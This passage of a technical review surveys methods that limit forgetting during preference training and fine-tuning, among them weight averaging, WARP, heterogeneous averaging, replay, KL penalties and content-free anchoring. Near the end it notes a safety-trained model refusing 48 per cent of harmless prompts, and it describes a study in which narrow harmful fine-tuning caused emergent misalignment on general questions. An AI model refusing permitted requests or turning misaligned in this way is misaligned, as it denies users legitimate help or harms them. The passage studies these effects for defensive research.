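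Fine-tuning is unlikely to cause such a swap, since the fine-tuned model starts from the pretrained weights and usually stays close to them. Suppose one unit multiplies its input by w, the next layer multiplies the result by v, and fine-tuning moves both from 1 to 1.2. For an input of 1, the output rises from 1 to 1.44, and the average of the two outputs is 1.22. Averaging the weights instead makes both 1.1, which gives an output of 1.21. The difference between the two results is α(1 − α) times the product of the two weight changes, so it is almost zero when the changes are small.

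Mixing the outputs themselves has a precise meaning. If the trained policy π has reached the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, then

π_0^(1−α) π^α ∝ π_0 exp(αr/β)

which is the optimum for a penalty coefficient of β/α. With β = 0.02 and α = 0.2, the mixture behaves as if the coefficient had been 0.1. This is exact for whole responses and approximate when the mixing happens token by token. The drawback is that mixing outputs normally means running both models. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, mix the two models' logits, the scores behind their token probabilities, during a further round of training. They used this to cut the number of tokens a 1.5B reasoning model needed by 55 per cent with no loss of performance. Averaging weights has no such formula behind it, so whether it works depends on the two models.

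### When the path between two models stays good

Two sets of weights are linearly mode connected if performance does not dip along the straight line between them. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) states the condition for rewards. A model made by averaging two models' weights must earn at least the average of their rewards, with the same weighting used for both averages. If one model scores 60 and the other 50, the model halfway between them must score at least 55. The swapped networks above fall far short of this condition.

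Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually pass this test, while models trained separately from scratch do not. The usual explanation is that pretraining keeps later training from moving the weights far apart. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) report measurements that fit this explanation, taken from separate policies trained from one Gemma 7B model. The policies' full weights pointed in almost the same direction, while the changes made by each run were nearly at right angles to one another, so the changes must have been small compared with the weights.

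Connectivity rules out a collapse, but averaging is only useful if it keeps more of the gain than of the damage. For small changes, the reward gain grows in proportion to α and the KL divergence in proportion to α², so moving halfway from the initial weights to the fine-tuned ones (α = 0.5) keeps half the gain with a quarter of the KL. Stopping training early gives much the same tradeoff, though, since Bai and colleagues found that reward grew with the square root of KL during training. Averaging can beat early stopping if the weights at the end of a long run lie in a better direction from the initial weights than those in the middle. Ramé and colleagues found evidence for this, as longer runs gave better models even at low KL when they then moved the weights further back toward the initial ones.

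### A comparison with other anchors

Lin, Lin and colleagues (*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, 2023) compared averaging with most of the alternatives on OpenLLaMA-3B, which they chose partly because its pretraining data are public. They trained it to follow instructions, producing θ0, then applied rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and they trained the model on the chosen responses with the next-token loss. The updated model wrote the responses for the next round.

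The team measured alignment by the learned reward and forgetting by performance on multiple-choice question answering (ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation scores kept falling, while question answering scores improved at first and then declined. The baseline was θ0, so these results don't include anything the model lost in instruction training.

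| Method | How it limits change | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps the model from an earlier round | Rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 of 10 |
| L1 penalty | Penalises the absolute size of weight changes | 0.04 to 1 |
| L2 penalty | Penalises the squared size of weight changes | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | Ranks 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Penalises differences from θ0's outputs | 0.00001 to 0.1 |
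| Averaging | Interpolates after training | α from 0 to 1 |

Every method reduced forgetting but lost some reward. Averaging had a better trade-off curve between reward and test scores than nearly all the others.

The comparison also included Elastic Reset, which keeps a running average of the policy's weights during reinforcement learning. It periodically resets the policy to that average and the average to the initial model, then continues training. This moves the policy back, unlike the reference resets described earlier, which move the anchor forward to the policy. Its developers reported more reward and less drift in the same number of steps, but averaging once at the end of training did better in this comparison.

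It is surprising that averaging outperforms the L2 penalty. Fully optimising the penalised objective gives the highest reward of any model at the same distance from θ0, including averaged models. Either the penalised runs did not reach their optimum, or distance in the weights is a poor predictor of forgetting.

The training data may also have favoured averaging. Lin and colleagues tested the penalties, LoRA and distillation by training θ0 on the best responses saved from an ordinary run. Those models learned from another policy's samples, whereas the model used for averaging had apparently learned from its own. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that training on saved responses causes only slightly more forgetting, so this difference probably explains at most a small part of the gap.

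### Against replay and the KL penalty

To test replay, Lin and colleagues mixed random passages from OpenLLaMA's pretraining data into rejection-sampling fine-tuning, much as PPO-ptx mixes pretraining data into PPO. They varied the amount of pretraining text from a quarter to four times the amount of alignment data. Replay had a better trade-off than averaging on reading comprehension but a worse one on question answering and translation.

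The team attributes this to the replayed text covering too little of the pretraining corpus. With 400 million tokens of alignment data, the largest setting replayed four times as many tokens, or 1.6 billion out of 1.2 trillion, which is about 0.13 per cent. The paper gives the share as about 0.01 per cent in one place and 0.03 per cent in another. The 0.03 per cent figure matches 400 million tokens, without the fourfold replay.

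Random selection keeps each kind of text in roughly its original proportion, so even a small sample can be representative. Text that makes up one token in 10,000 would still supply 160,000 of the 1.6 billion replayed tokens. Low coverage is therefore a more convincing explanation for the results on translation, which may need rare parallel text, than for those on everyday common sense. All the replay runs used the next-token loss. The team did not test matching the old model's probabilities on the same passages, which might have worked better.

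The comparison with the KL penalty used PPO with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave up much less reward for the same protection. The range was narrow because PPO was unstable. In more than 20 runs with coefficients below 0.05, the policy collapsed before reaching its highest reward. OpenAI had varied its coefficient up to 2.0, but the numbers are not directly comparable because the right value depends on the scale of the reward. A penalty computed on preference prompts also has the blind spot described earlier, which could explain why averaging protected reading and translation better.

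These results are for a 3-billion-parameter model, and the reward used in the comparison can be over-optimized. If the final policy had begun to exploit the reward model, a lower reward after averaging might not mean worse answers. The comparison would then understate the benefits of both averaging and early stopping.

### Different ratios for different layers

Lin and colleagues next divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the others as they were after preference training. Averaging only the block nearest the input raised both the reward and the test scores. Models trained with DPO and PPO showed the same pattern.

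Their explanation is that different models rely on different features, meaning the patterns a network detects in its input. Suppose two models do similar tasks, each relies on n features, and they share n_o of them. Each feature fails with probability p. In a simplified classifier, accuracy rises with a quantity that is (1 − p)√n for one model and

√2 (1 − p) n / √(n + n_o)

for the average of the two. With n = 10 and p = 0.5, this quantity is 1.58 for a single model. For the average it is 2.24 if the models share no features and 1.83 if they share five. If they share all ten, it is 1.58 again and averaging adds nothing. For unrelated tasks, the proof finds no benefit from averaging. The team argues that chatting and translating look most alike in the early layers, where both depend on good representations of words, so averaging should help most there.

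The theory fits the result for the early layers, but it can't explain the trade-off between reward and old abilities. In the simplified classifier, the averaged model is never worse than either specialist at that specialist's own task, but the real averaged models usually lost some reward as they regained old abilities.

Heterogeneous model averaging (HMA) uses this difference between layers by giving each of the three blocks its own α. It keeps the mean of the three values fixed and searches for the combination with the highest reward. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, it samples about 2,000 high-reward responses from the trained policy and picks the α values that make them most probable. With all three training methods, HMA had a better trade-off curve than plain averaging. Using six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than using three, probably because the extra freedom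 let the search increase reward while reducing reading comprehension.

HMA needs no data from the abilities it is meant to protect. This is an advantage over AdaMerging, an existing method that uses labelled examples of a task to choose a ratio for every layer. When the team ran AdaMerging with reading-comprehension examples, it did little to preserve common sense.

The team then applied HMA to two public 7B models trained with DPO. Zephyr-7B-β comes from Mistral-7B, and the other model from Gemma-7B. The win rate is against GPT-4's answers, with GPT-4 as judge:

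| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With HMA | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With HMA | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, so the method probably doesn't just improve some scores at the expense of others, but most of the gains are small. The table has no row for the models before DPO, so it doesn't show how much of the original loss HMA recovered. Plain averaging also had a good trade-off curve on the Mistral model when an open preference model judged the answers.

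Lin and colleagues ran HMA on Zephyr-7B-β with a mean α of 0.2, which they recommend because it reduced the alignment tax without lowering the reward. By the paper's formula, this model has moved only a fifth of the way from θ0 to the fine-tuned weights, so the reward would have to rise steeply at first and then level off. Other training runs may not follow this pattern, so a developer would do better to test several values than to copy this one. They acknowledge that HMA reduces the tax but doesn't eliminate it.

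### WARP: averaging in three places

Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind use averaging during training as well as after it. Their method, WARP, starts from an SFT model and repeats the following steps:

1. Train two or more policies separately by reinforcement learning. The KL reference for each is a moving average of that policy's own weights.
2. Merge the trained policies into one.
3. Move the merged model part of the way back toward the weights where the round began, and start the next round from there.

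In the first step, every update moves the reference 1 per cent of the way to the current policy:

θ_ref ← 0.99 θ_ref + 0.01 θ

After 100 updates, the starting model still makes up 37 per cent of the reference. After 1,000 it makes up less than 0.01 per cent, so for most of a 9,000-update run the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it gets from the starting model. With a fixed SFT reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 when β was 0.1 and −0.46 when β was 0.01. With no penalty, the KL reached the team's cut-off of 200 after about 1,000 updates. The moving reference gave more reward than the fixed one at either β, and a better trade-off between reward and KL.

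*Model Soup for Better RLHF* (Chegini, 2024) also uses averaged weights as the KL reference. Its method, SALSA, outperformed PPO on three open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Chegini attributes the gain to a more robust reference, which lets the policy explore further from its starting point without becoming unstable.

WARP's second step merges policies trained on the same reward and the same prompts, with the prompts in different orders. The weight changes from separate runs are nearly at right angles, so an ordinary average shortens them. If one run changes two weights by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is 71 per cent as long as either. Spherical interpolation (SLERP) keeps the original length by using (0.71, 0.71). In the experiments, SLERP produced a merged policy with a higher reward than either original and a slightly higher KL. Ordinary averaging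 lowered the KL but raised the reward less.

The third step is the interpolation described at the start of this section, with the merged policy as the new model. WARP moves 30 per cent of the way from the round's starting weights to the merged policy. Moving back towards the starting weights reduced the KL by a larger proportion than the reward, and the resulting curve of reward against KL lay above those of the runs that produced the policies. No policy can have a higher reward than the KL-penalised optimum at the same KL, so the ordinary runs must have fallen well short of that optimum. Merging up to five policies improved the curve further.

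Human or automatic preference scores can check whether the extra reward means better answers. In the comparisons below, a much better answer counts 1.5 points, a better one 1 and a slightly better one 0.5, with the same amounts subtracted for worse answers:

| Gemma 7B policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 1.1 release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving reference | 0.16 | 0.07 |
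| WARP, one round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The gains stopped after the third round. By then WARP had used about 46,000 updates across its six runs, compared with 9,000 for an ordinary run, so some of its lead could come from the extra training. Ramé and colleagues regard the extra training as an advantage because it gives developers a way to improve alignment with more computation.

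The three-round model also beat Google's release on all six reported benchmarks. It scored 66.8 on GSM8K, compared with 55.6 for the release, and 31.0 on MATH, compared with 25.6. The gain on MMLU was smaller, from 56.4 to 57.6. But WARP didn't start from Google's release, so these figures don't measure forgetting. The paper mostly uses KL from the SFT model to measure forgetting, and the previous section showed that KL can track the loss of a particular ability only loosely.

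### How merging can miss the best trade-off

WARP merges policies that all learn from the same reward, while *Rewarded soups* merges policies trained on different rewards. In one experiment, the team trained LLaMA-7B to summarise news, once with a reward for completeness and once with a reward for factual accuracy. Averaging the two sets of weights in different proportions gave a range of compromises from two training runs. The usual alternative is a separate run for each weighting of the two rewards.

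The team compared averaging with separate training by measuring the area between each trade-off curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better. Separate training did better on news summaries, scoring 0.340 against 0.367 for averaging. On Reddit posts, averaging was slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186. The paper's working hypothesis is that the averaged models include every best trade-off, and it proves that this holds approximately for certain quadratic rewards.

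A model with two weights, x and y, is enough to show that the hypothesis can fail. Let the two rewards be

R1 = −(x² + 9y²)

R2 = −(9(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²)

Training on R1 alone leads to (0, 0), and training on R2 alone leads to (1, 1). Every average of the two has the form (t, t).

| Weights (x, y) | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), trained on R1 | 0 | −10 |
| (1, 1), trained on R2 | −10 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5), their average | −2.5 | −2.5 |
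| (0.9, 0.1) | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The last model is much better than the halfway average on both rewards, and no other average matches it, since R1 ≥ −0.9 requires t ≤ 0.3 and R2 ≥ −0.9 requires t ≥ 0.7. Apart from the two trained models themselves, none of the averages is on the Pareto frontier, because each can be improved on both rewards. At (t, t), raising x by a small amount ε and lowering y by the same amount increases R1 by 16tε and R2 by 16(1 − t)ε to first order, and both are positive for averages strictly between the two trained models.

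The example satisfies linear connectivity, since the halfway model scores −2.5 on each reward and the condition requires only −5. It also has the quadratic form assumed in the proof, so "approximately" can allow a large gap when the two rewards depend most on different weights. The measured curves differ only slightly, which suggests that the gap was modest for LLaMA's summaries.

The same problem can affect averaging before and after preference training, with R1 as an old ability and R2 as the new reward. HMA's separate ratios would help here. If x and y were separate blocks with a mean α of 0.5, maximising R2 would give ratios of 0.9 and 0.1, which produce the better model in the table. This works because the new reward depends mainly on one weight and the old ability on the other. If both depended mainly on the same weight, HMA could raise the reward only by damaging the ability further.

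Training on both objectives at once also solves this, because the search can then leave the straight line. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, maximises one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. Maximising R1 with R2 held at or above −0.9 gives exactly (0.9, 0.1). However, using this method to preserve old abilities requires measuring each one during training, and averaging is useful largely because it doesn't require those measurements.

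## Old text or the old model: inputs and targets of an anchor

Weight averaging needs no text, but an anchor inside the training loss needs inputs to work on. When OpenAI found that pretraining text restored abilities that a stronger KL penalty could not, it had changed two things at once. The inputs were passages of general text instead of customer prompts. The target was the token that came next in the passage, whereas a KL penalty has the old model's probabilities as its target. Treating inputs and targets as separate choices gives four kinds of anchor:

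| Inputs | Target: the tokens of the text | Target: the old model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-training prompts | Next-token loss on preferred responses, as added to DPO | Standard KL penalty |
| General text | The pretraining term of PPO-ptx | KL to the old model on general text |

OpenAI did not try the bottom-right combination. It runs each passage through the frozen and current models, compares their next-token probabilities at every position, and adds the average forward KL to the loss. Unlike the pretraining term of PPO-ptx, this KL term penalises any change in the predictions, including improvements.

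### When the old model writes the text

As with SFT data, the next-token loss on any text is the forward KL from its source plus a constant. If the old model π_0 writes the text, this becomes

E[ −log π(z) ] = KL(π_0 || π) + H(π_0)

where the average is over passages z sampled from π_0, and H(π_0) is the old model's entropy, which training cannot change. On average, then, the next-token loss on self-generated text has the same gradient as forward KL. A developer without the pretraining corpus can still build this anchor.

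A single sampled token is a noisy substitute for a full set of probabilities. Suppose the old model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and fine-tuning has not yet changed them. The gradient of the KL with respect to the model's logits is the current probabilities minus the old ones, which is zero, so the anchor doesn't change the model. The next-token loss replaces the old probabilities with 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others. If the third token is sampled, the gradient is (0.6, 0.3, −0.9), and the update makes that token more likely even though the model had not drifted. These gradients cancel out over many samples, but a small batch may contain too few samples for that.

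With text from another source, they don't cancel. If the third token follows half the time in that text, the next-token loss keeps raising its probability towards 0.5. The KL on the same text is still zero, because its target is the old model's prediction, whoever wrote the text.

### Testing the missing combination

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, compared these anchors directly. They pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general educational text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. The loss was

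L = L_new + λ L_replay

with λ set to 10. The replay loss was either the next-token loss or the KL to the original model. For self-generated text, the original model wrote passages starting from nothing but a token identifying the corpus.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well, but its loss on the original text rose. KL on replayed text caused the least forgetting, and self-generated text worked as well as real text. The next-token loss caused only slightly more forgetting. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning.

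The choice of target mattered much more in a second experiment, which trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data are not public, so the team used pretraining text from OLMo 3, an open model, instead. They also had Llama write its own replay text, giving it only the token that marks the start of a text. It produced documents much like pretraining data, even though an instruction-tuned model may be poor at inventing user requests. The documents included the title of a medical trial, a history of the Cinderella story and some Python code.

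The team measured forgetting by average accuracy on MMLU and two other tests of science and general knowledge. Replay with the KL loss almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. Replaying OLMo's text with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this forced the model to learn an entirely new distribution, as in the three-token example. They attribute the remaining difference between the two losses on self-generated text to noise from small batches.

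OpenAI took the passages for PPO-ptx from GPT-3's own pretraining data. If someone without that corpus copies the method using other web text, the same loss could become a second source of drift.

### Capacity and learning rate

Replay cannot prevent forgetting in a model that has no spare capacity. Estimates cited by Marek and colleagues put the capacity of a language model at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can store at most about 3 megabytes. They pretrained two such models on a mixture of English and Spanish, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without losing any English, while the heavily trained one lost some English with every gain in Spanish. Changing the penalty coefficient only changed the balance between that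 gain and loss.

In a related test, a strong penalty stopped small or heavily trained models from reaching the target loss on Spanish even after 100 passes through the data. Larger models that started from the same pretraining loss forgot less, but replay reduced forgetting more than size did. The penalty is most likely to block learning in small models that companies train for a long time to make them cheap to run, since some are trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter. It may block preference training less often than language learning, if preference training mostly changes which existing behaviours a model shows, but none of these experiments tested that.

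The learning rate also affects forgetting. The team fine-tuned 6-million-parameter models at different rates until all reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower rates caused less forgetting, with or without replay, but took more updates. Below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of updates without reducing forgetting further. With replay, a model could train at a high rate, reach the same loss much sooner and still forget little. The team mixed old and new text in each batch and used the next-token loss on all of it, so this target, which takes less compute, can be good enough when the replayed text matches the old distribution.

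All of these were supervised tests on fixed text. They had no reward model whose errors the trained model could exploit, and the training data did not shift as the model changed. Most of the models had at most 46 million parameters.

### Random tokens as inputs

*CFA* studies the question in reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. It trains versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on one task at a time, either planning a path across a grid (Navigation), answering multiple-choice questions about medical images (MedBookVQA) or solving visual puzzles (Puzzle). It then tests each model on ten unrelated benchmarks and reports changes as percentages of the original score.

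The largest drop in these reinforcement learning runs without an anchor was 67 per cent, on a test of counting objects, after training the smallest model on MedBookVQA. All ten scores fell in that run, by 36 per cent on average, although the paper's summary presents such drops as hidden behind flat averages. In other runs, a flat average did hide a large drop. After GRPO training on Navigation, the 2B model's average rose by 0.4 per cent while its counting score fell by 40.5 per cent. Of the 68 runs that learned their task well enough to be included, 20 had an average change better than −5 per cent but lost more than 20 per cent on their worst benchmark.

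The remedy is an anchor whose inputs are random tokens. The researchers draw 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary, run the original model on them once and store a summary of its predictions. During training, they penalise the current model for predicting differently from the original on these sequences. The target has to be the old model, because a next-token loss on random tokens would train the model to produce noise.

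The penalty, called content-free anchoring (CFA), compares predictions by meaning instead of using KL. A language model represents each token by a vector, its embedding, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. CFA averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and penalises the squared distance between the original model's average and the fine-tuned model's. Suppose "big", "large" and "red" have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1). Moving a probability of 0.4 from "big" to "large" gives a squared distance of 0.0032, while moving it from "big" to "red" gives 0.32, a hundred times as much. KL doesn't depend on meaning, so it is the same for both changes if "large" and "red" start out equally likely. CFA also gives more weight to positions where the original model's probability was split among a few candidates.

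A set of runs on Navigation with the 2B model comes close to separating inputs from targets. The original model solved 3.5 per cent of the Navigation problems. "Curated" inputs are real images and text, which the researchers chose to cover five kinds of ability:

| Inputs of the anchor | What it compares | Navigation accuracy (%) | Change on worst benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with GRPO | – | 70.8 | −40.5 |
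| Navigation prompts, with GRPO | KL | 75.7 | −33.2 |
| None, with GSPO | – | 78.7 | −27.9 |
| Curated | KL | 82.9 | −15.3 |
| Random tokens | KL | 84.2 | −14.5 |
| Random tokens | KL, weighted by position | 91.9 | −5.8 |
| Curated | Embeddings, weighted by position | 85.7 | −14.1 |
| Random tokens | Embeddings, weighted by position (CFA) | 87.0 | −3.5 |

With a KL penalty on the training prompts, the model still lost a third of one ability. Applying KL to inputs unrelated to the task roughly halved the worst loss compared with GSPO alone, and random tokens worked as well as real data. Much of the further improvement came from the weighting, which also worked with KL. The gap between the weighted KL on random tokens and CFA is too small to mean much, because scores typically varied by 2 to 5 points between runs with different random seeds. The comparison is also imperfect because the penalty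 on Navigation prompts was used with a different algorithm from the other anchors, and because the GRPO run without an anchor used weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero and may have added to its losses.

Random inputs needed a larger set to work. The worst loss under CFA was 14.6 per cent with 320 sequences and 3.3 per cent with 2,560.

Across the nine combinations of task and model size, CFA's score on its worst-affected benchmark fell by between 0.1 and 9.1 per cent. The largest fall was 20.2 per cent with curated anchors, 36.0 per cent with the KL penalty on training prompts, 53.2 per cent with GSPO alone and 64.7 per cent with CPO, the penalty on weight changes described earlier. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that strongly affected the original model's predictions, the score fell by 94.1 per cent in one case. These figures exclude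 baseline runs that gained less than 80 per cent of the reinforcement learning baselines' median gain on the new task.

The researchers also tried averaging the original 2B weights with those of the GSPO model trained on Navigation. The best average solved 71.5 per cent of the problems and lost 10.1 per cent on its worst benchmark, so CFA did better on both measures. The model halfway between the two scored only 38.3 on questions about real-world photographs, while the original scored 58.4 and the trained model 59.2. Linear mode connectivity, which usually makes averaging safe, evidently failed for that ability. The study did not include PPO-ptx as a baseline, so it cannot show how random tokens compare with replayed pretraining text.

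The same settings also worked on two other vision-language models. On InternVL3.5-1B, CFA cut GSPO's worst loss from 43.1 to 5.1 per cent, and on Gemma 4 E2B from 48.0 to 3.6. CFA also worked with SFT, where the worst loss fell from 78.8 to 9.1 per cent and accuracy on the medical task dropped only from 95.1 to 92.5. Four text-only models lost much less from reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, at most 7.2 per cent on any benchmark, which is in line with *RL's Razor*. CFA reduced that loss to 1.7 per cent.

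### What the inputs have to cover

The theory behind CFA explains how meaningless inputs can protect a meaningful ability. For a small change Δ in the weights, the anchor loss and the drift on some ability are both approximately quadratic:

anchor loss ≈ Δᵀ G_a Δ

drift on the ability ≈ Δᵀ G_b Δ

The matrices G_a and G_b record how strongly each direction in the weights affects predictions on the anchor inputs and on the ability's own inputs, respectively. The transfer coefficient κ is the largest ratio of drift to anchor loss over all the directions in which training moves. To this approximation, drift on the ability is at most κ times the anchor loss. If some direction damages the ability without affecting predictions on the anchor inputs, κ is infinite and the anchor loss puts no bound on the drift. In the French-translation example, κ is infinite for English prompts if training can move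 in a direction that damages French translation without affecting predictions on those prompts.

A model with two weights shows what real data can add. Let x and y be the changes in the weights. The loss is 9x² for curated anchors and x² + y² for random anchors. The drift is 9x² in reading comprehension and y² in French.

| Ability | κ with curated anchors | κ with random anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 1 | 9 |
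| French | Infinite | 1 |

The curated anchors give a guarantee nine times as tight as the random anchors do for reading, which they represent, but no guarantee for French, which they miss. *CFA* proves that this pattern is general. The advantage of any curated set over random anchors is at most the largest ratio between their anchor losses, which is 9 here. A developer can compute this ratio without data from the abilities at risk, and it is finite if the random anchors respond to every direction in which training moves the model. The advantage of random anchors over a curated set has no such limit.

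The content of the anchors therefore helps when a developer knows what needs protecting, and results on six further benchmarks support this. With the curated anchors, which included text in images, the model lost only 0.9 per cent on a text-recognition test, compared with 7.4 per cent with CFA. The curated anchors did not cover diagrams, and on a diagram test the model lost 6.5 per cent with them and nothing with CFA.

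The theorem holds only near the starting weights, and a Navigation run left the region where the researchers consider the approximation reliable within the first 120 of its 600 updates. The theorem also does not show that κ is small for random tokens in a large model. Random tokens never pass through the part of Qwen3-VL that processes images, so anchoring on them gives no guarantee for weights that training changes there. And when the new task and an old ability depend on the same direction, no anchor can prevent damage along it without also slowing learning. Redefining the arithmetic operators, which nearly halved one model's GSM8K score, is partly a conflict of this kind.

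The researchers could check the coefficient exactly only in a network with 4,810 parameters and ten artificial abilities. Its rank correlation with the losses in those abilities was 0.93 when they calculated it from the directions in which training had actually moved. The correlation was about 0.64 when they estimated the directions beforehand, as a developer would have to.

### Why InstructGPT's KL sweep may have failed

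OpenAI's KL penalty did not bring back the lost abilities, even at 100 times its usual strength. The newer results suggest that the problem was the penalty's inputs rather than its target. This is an inference, since neither of the newer studies trained a model on human preferences or used GPT-3.

Marek and colleagues found that when the inputs are general text, the old model's predictions are at least as good a target as the text's own tokens. In the Navigation runs, a KL penalty had little effect when applied to the task's own prompts and much more when applied to other inputs. OpenAI's penalty used the better target, the old model's predictions, but only on customer prompts. Some changes to the weights that damaged reading comprehension or translation probably had little effect on the responses to those prompts. The penalty for such changes would then be small, and even multiplied by 100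 it would remain small compared with one that measures the damage directly. The reward depended on the same responses that the penalty held in place, which would explain why the reward fell so sharply at high coefficients.

On this reading, PPO-ptx succeeded because of its inputs, despite the noisier target. Pretraining text may not have been necessary, if random tokens would have covered the same directions. A KL penalty to GPT-3 on general text should then also have restored reading comprehension, but without lifting HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, because matching the old model's predictions would not improve on them.

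Other explanations remain possible. OpenAI's penalty was a reverse KL on the policy's own responses, whereas Marek and colleagues used forward KL on fixed text. PPO-ptx also had far more text available. Running all four combinations from one SFT model, with the same reward and the same number of anchor tokens, would settle the question.

### Replay from an earlier model in 2026

Developers now often generate replay data from an earlier version of the model. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes how Locai Labs, a British company, adapted NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super to Welsh, British culture and command-line work. The training set included 8,200 chat responses and about 2,000 long reasoning traces generated by the unmodified Nemotron, and 15,000 conversations from its original post-training data. Together, these three sets made up 22 per cent of the samples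 but about a tenth of the tokens.

Jupiter-N used the next-token loss on all its training data. On the chat responses that Nemotron wrote, this loss approximates forward KL to Nemotron on those prompts, so the method protects chat and instruction following more directly than documents would. With reasoning on, the IFEval score stayed at 90.2 and the GSM8K score rose from 93.6 to 94.0. With reasoning off, accuracy on a Welsh science test rose from 54 to 72 per cent. These results compare Jupiter-N only with Nemotron, so they don't show how much replay contributed. Training was also a single pass through the data using LoRA, which might have caused little forgetting even without replay.

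Replay can also use on-policy distillation, which trains the new model to match the old model's full predictions on the new model's own responses. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student this way on logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following in turn, with a specialist teacher for each. While learning a new subject, the student also practised prompts from earlier ones, with a frozen copy of itself from the end of the previous stage as the teacher.

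Without replay, the student ended 6.2 points below one that had learned all five subjects at once, averaged over 14 benchmarks. Seven replay steps for each earlier subject in every stage closed 5.8 points of that gap, while a fixed budget shared among the earlier subjects closed only 3.8. Saving a copy of the model after every stage and learning from all the copies at the end closed 5.9, but required storing them. Replaying seven steps per earlier subject took 70 steps over five subjects and would take 315 over ten. It also lowered the score on the newest subject compared with the shared budget.

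When the five specialists' weights were merged with no further training, a plain average scored below every version of replay, but TIES, a merging method designed to reduce interference between models, beat every trained model, by more than 3 points in the best case. Qiu notes that the conditions favoured merging, because all five specialists came from the same student and their weights differed from the student's by at most half a per cent. Unlike replay, the best merge also required keeping every specialist until the end.

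Some developers repair the damage afterwards by distilling from earlier checkpoints. According to Qiu, GLM-5's post-training ends with a distillation stage that uses the final checkpoint of each earlier stage as a teacher. Qiu also cites a case in which fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents cut its IFEval score from 85 to 79. Distilling from the earlier model on prompts unrelated to the documents then raised the score to 83.

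When a developer knows which ability is at risk, an anchor may need only a few well-chosen prompts. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained agents in which one language model chooses an action, criticises it and proposes a better one. Training gradually weakened the model's ability to follow the instructions for these supporting roles, until the agent's score collapsed to zero. A KL penalty towards the initial model, computed on the prompts for those roles, prevented the collapse and allowed longer training. The extra training barely improved the final scores, so Hong and colleagues left the penalty out and stopped each run before the collapse.

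## What anchors do to safe behaviour and variety of output

An anchor can preserve its reference's faults as well as its abilities, as PPO-ptx did with GPT-3's. An aligned reference may have the fault of refusing unhelpfully. Sun and colleagues' safety-trained 7B model, for example, refused 48 per cent of harmless prompts that looked dangerous. If it were the reference, a policy that answered all of those prompts would have a KL divergence from it of at least 0.65 nats on them, so a KL penalty would discourage the improvement. A pretrained reference that complies with most harmful requests would discourage good refusals in the same way.

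A developer has to decide which of a reference policy's behaviours to keep before choosing it. The choice of reference matters most when fine-tuning on a narrow task damages good behaviour on other tasks.

### When a narrow task spoils general behaviour

Emergent misalignment is a hard test for an anchor because the harm appears on prompts unlike the training data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each. They asked each model open-ended general questions and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers.

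They tried several defences during fine-tuning. Their KL penalty compares the model with the original on the fine-tuning examples. LDIFS penalises changes in the network's internal activations on the same examples. Interleaving adds ordinary instruction data equal to 5 per cent of the fine-tuning set. Interleaving++ selects that data by picking answers that are much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned model, and leaves out refusals.

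A defence should also let the model learn what a customer asks for, even if the task is unusual. The team therefore counted harmful answers within the training domain as successful learning. They also trained models on arithmetic with swapped operators and on reading questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer. All figures are percentages, and the first three columns average the four harmful datasets:

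| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers within the domain | Arithmetic with + and × swapped | Faroese questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
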